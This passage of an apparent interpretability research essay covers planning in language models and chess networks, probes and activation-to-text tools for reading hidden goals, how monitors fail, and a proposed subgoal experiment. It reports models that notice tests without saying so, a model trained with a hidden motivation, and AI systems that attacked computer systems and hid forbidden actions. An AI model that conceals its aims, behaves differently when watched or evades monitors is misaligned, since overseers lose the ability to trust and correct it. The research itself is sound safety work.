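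The same models planned less when they completed rhyming couplets. When the researchers changed the features for the rhyme at the end of the first line, the larger models ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words before the rhyme didn't suit the new ending any better than the original words had. The result was stronger in an earlier experiment on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, where replacing the planned rhyme also changed the words leading up to it. Nobody has redirected Leela in this way.

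Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used probing and patching on couplets in three families of open models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break. They then patched in activations at the line break from a couplet with a different rhyme. This made Gemma-3-27B produce that rhyme up to 63% of the time. It had almost no effect in the largest Qwen and Llama models, because they kept relying on the rhyming word in the first line. The probes found similar information in all three models, but only Gemma used it at the line break.

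The evidence on how common such planning is is mixed. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of it in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) reports that information about future words falls sharply with distance, although it grows as a text gets longer. All these open models are much weaker than the best current ones, so they are a poor guide to how far ahead a frontier model plans.

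### Reading goals from activations

A planned rhyme is easy to check because the model soon writes it, but a hidden goal may never appear in the output. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a tool that translates activations into sentences. One copy of a language model describes an activation, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that nothing in this training directly rewards a faithful description.

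Anthropic tested the tool on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to have a hidden motivation. The motivation produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. An auditor with the new tool identified the underlying motivation in 12–15% of attempts, without seeing the training data. With other interpretability tools, the figure was below 3%. This is clear progress, but the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time, even though the motivation affected much of what the model did.

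The tool also suggests that Claude models often detect that they are being tested without mentioning it in their output. Its descriptions mentioned this in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions and on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. These figures are hard to verify. The descriptions sometimes contain invented details, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods.

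Simpler probes have been unreliable on the same question. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) compares ten probes on four benchmarks. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1, the best had a median of 0.661. Another scored 0.931 on one benchmark but had a median of 0.485, so testing it on that benchmark alone would have greatly overstated how well it works in general.

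Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why Anthropic nevertheless relies more on such tools. Its interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand neural networks fully, but now concentrates on work likely to improve safety within 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Another is that AI systems have already attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to this. Anthropic has built monitors on tools that turn activations into text, but Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

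In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) described a similar change of direction at Google DeepMind. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the older aim, on the grounds that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is really going on. In Leela Zero, for example, only experiments on the mechanism showed that the activations resembling a simulated ladder had no effect on the move.

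### A readable concept is not an aim

Probes have detected information about threats and material in chess networks, but a network would need the same information to apply a heuristic or estimate a position's value, so these results don't by themselves show that it represents instrumental subgoals. The problem is worse in language models because they also represent what other people want. For example, an agent that reviews a program for sabotage has to represent sabotage, whatever its own aims are.

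A probe may detect something other than the concept it was meant to find. The title of *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes one example. Sion (2026) gives another in *Before the Choice*, a study of whether a language model represents the path it doesn't choose. In one experiment, a probe could succeed by identifying the chosen path and ruling it out. After Sion removed this shortcut, accuracy was 52.1%, not significantly better than the 50% expected by chance.

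A safety monitor doesn't have to prove that an agent has an aim, because a signal that often accompanies harmful plans may be enough to justify a closer look. But harmful plans may be rare, in which case most alarms could be false. Suppose that 10 out of 100,000 runs contain a harmful plan, and that a monitor flags 90% of these runs and 1% of the others. It will catch nine harmful plans and raise about 1,000 false alarms. To find the nine, investigators then need some other way to distinguish an agent that pursues sabotage from one that merely represents it.

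### A working plan need not decide the action

In many forgotten puzzles, Leela computes a winning line and then plays a safer move. A detector that found the winning line would have predicted the wrong move. Similarly, a detector may flag a harmful plan that a general agent would not have carried out.

An agent that works for hours has many chances to return to a plan. Leela's search program finds the winning move in nearly all the forgotten puzzles, although the network alone never plays it. Long written reasoning could likewise lead an agent back to a plan it doesn't act on at first. Researchers should therefore measure a harmful plan's influence over a whole run, even if it didn't affect the next step.

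Written reasoning doesn't always show when a model made its decision, either. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) uses linear probes to detect a model's decision to call an outside tool, such as a search engine. The written reasoning may come after this decision and merely justify it. To test this, the researchers suppress or inject the signal for the decision and observe how the reasoning changes. The same method could show whether a suspected subgoal affects an agent's later reasoning as well as its next action.

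### Instrumental behaviour without a subgoal

The power-seeking theorems describe which actions are useful for many goals, not how an agent chooses them. A software agent might request more permissions than it needs because it learned from the work of people who usually did. It would then gather resources without representing a subgoal that a probe could detect.

Subgoals are more likely in capable general agents than in chess networks, because an agent in an unfamiliar situation may have to work out what its goal requires instead of relying on stored habits. But they aren't necessary, since an agent can handle many situations by combining familiar patterns. GPT-OSS-20B collected the key in every grid with a locked door, for example, but it could have done so because "keys open doors" is a very familiar pattern.

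Failing to find a subgoal in an agent is not evidence that the agent is safe, because unneeded permissions are equally dangerous whether the agent acquires them from habit or as part of a plan. The difference does help predict what the agent will do next. An agent with a subgoal should look for another way to get a permission after a refusal, and stop seeking it when its task no longer requires it. An agent acting from habit may give up at the first refusal, but may also keep asking when the permission is useless.

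### Whether games are good test beds

Jenner wrote in 2024 that the look-ahead results were scientifically interesting but "only mildly useful for AI safety", a personal view that his co-authors might not share. Much of the concern about learned search involves systems with an explicit objective that could be swapped for another while the search stays the same. Jenner thinks Leela probably doesn't contain anything like this. Its search, if it has one, probably depends on many chess-specific rules, and it need not represent the objective of winning anywhere. He also doubts that a vague understanding of a network's algorithm would be directly useful for safety, since probes may find the dangerous parts more easily.

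These are good reasons not to treat Leela as a small version of a scheming agent, but weaker reasons not to use games to check methods. In a game, researchers can find out when a method gives the wrong answer, and a method that fails there deserves little trust where nobody knows the answer. Ma and Rui cite the work on chess and Othello as a motivation for their experiments, and their comparison of probing with patching follows the same logic as the work on Leela.

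Jenner expects that using a weaker network to filter out easy puzzles will be useful beyond chess. The remaining puzzles show the behaviour that distinguishes the stronger model, so researchers waste less effort on simple patterns that both models have learned.

Simple worlds also make it easier to tell a lack of skill from a lack of purpose. The GPT-OSS-20B study first used grids where fog hid distant squares. Even GPT-5.1-Thinking, a frontier model at the time, backtracked needlessly and walked towards known dead ends, which would have looked like a weak commitment to the goal.

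### An experiment that changes the final goal

Researchers could combine these methods to test for a subgoal in a language model. They would need a model whose activations they can change, and a fully visible grid with a key, a locked door, a red square, and a blue square. They would keep the grid the same and change the instruction.

| Instruction | Use of the key | If collecting the key is a subgoal | If the model has a heuristic or proxy goal |
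|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the red square, behind the door | Necessary | Takes the key | Takes the key |
| Reach the blue square, on the near side | None | Leaves the key | Often takes the key |
| Reach the blue square without carrying anything | Harmful | Avoids the key | Often takes the key |

Behaviour alone could not settle the matter, so the experiment would continue inside the network:

1. The researchers keep only grids that the model can solve under all three instructions and a much smaller model can't. This removes cases where the model simply fails to understand the task.
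2. They train a probe to predict, before the first step, whether the model will collect the key. In half the grids, the red and blue squares change places, so that the colour in the instruction doesn't give away the answer. Sion proves that a predictor can't beat 50% on such balanced pairs if it receives only information that is the same in both members. The researchers also train the probe on a weaker model, to see how much it can work out by itself.
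3. They remove the representation that the probe has found and measure how this affects the model's moves towards the key. Since patching single layers did little in GPT-OSS-20B, they may have to change several layers together. Random changes of the same size serve as a control.
4. They block the usual route to the key and check whether the same representation leads the model there by another one.
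5. They change the instruction halfway through a run, when the model is already on its way to the key.

The third step gives a simple measure. Let p be the probability that the model moves towards the key, and p₀ the same probability after the representation has been removed. The effect of the representation is

E = log(p / (1 − p)) − log(p₀ / (1 − p₀))

and its dependence on the goal is D = E(key needed) − E(key useless).

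Suppose that removing the representation lowers the probability from 95% to 50% when the key is needed, and from 17% to 15% when it is useless. The effects are 2.94 and 0.15, so D is about 2.8. The representation has little effect unless the key helps, as expected if it encodes a subgoal. Now suppose that the probability falls from 95% to 73% when the key is needed and from 60% to 18% when it is useless. Both effects are about 1.9, so D is close to zero, and the representation steers the model toward keys whether or not they serve its goal.

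Even a large D could come from two separate sets of habits, as it could in a network trained on both ordinary chess and the losing variant. To test for this, the researchers should add a goal described in a new way, such as reaching the square farthest from the red one, and place that square behind the door in some grids. If the same representation becomes influential exactly when this goal requires the key, separate habits are a much less plausible explanation.

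The instruction sets the final goal in this experiment, but the goals that worry safety researchers may come from training and conflict with the instruction. To study such goals, researchers could train several copies of a model to have different hidden goals and give them all the same task. Investigators who don't know which copy has which goal would then try to find each copy's subgoals. Anthropic's test with the chocolate recipes is a first step toward this, but it used only one hidden motivation.

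A grid with a key is also an obvious test, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Researchers could repeat the experiment in ordinary software work, with permission to open a folder in place of the key. Only some of the tasks would require opening the folder. The researchers could then compare D in the software tasks with D in the grid.
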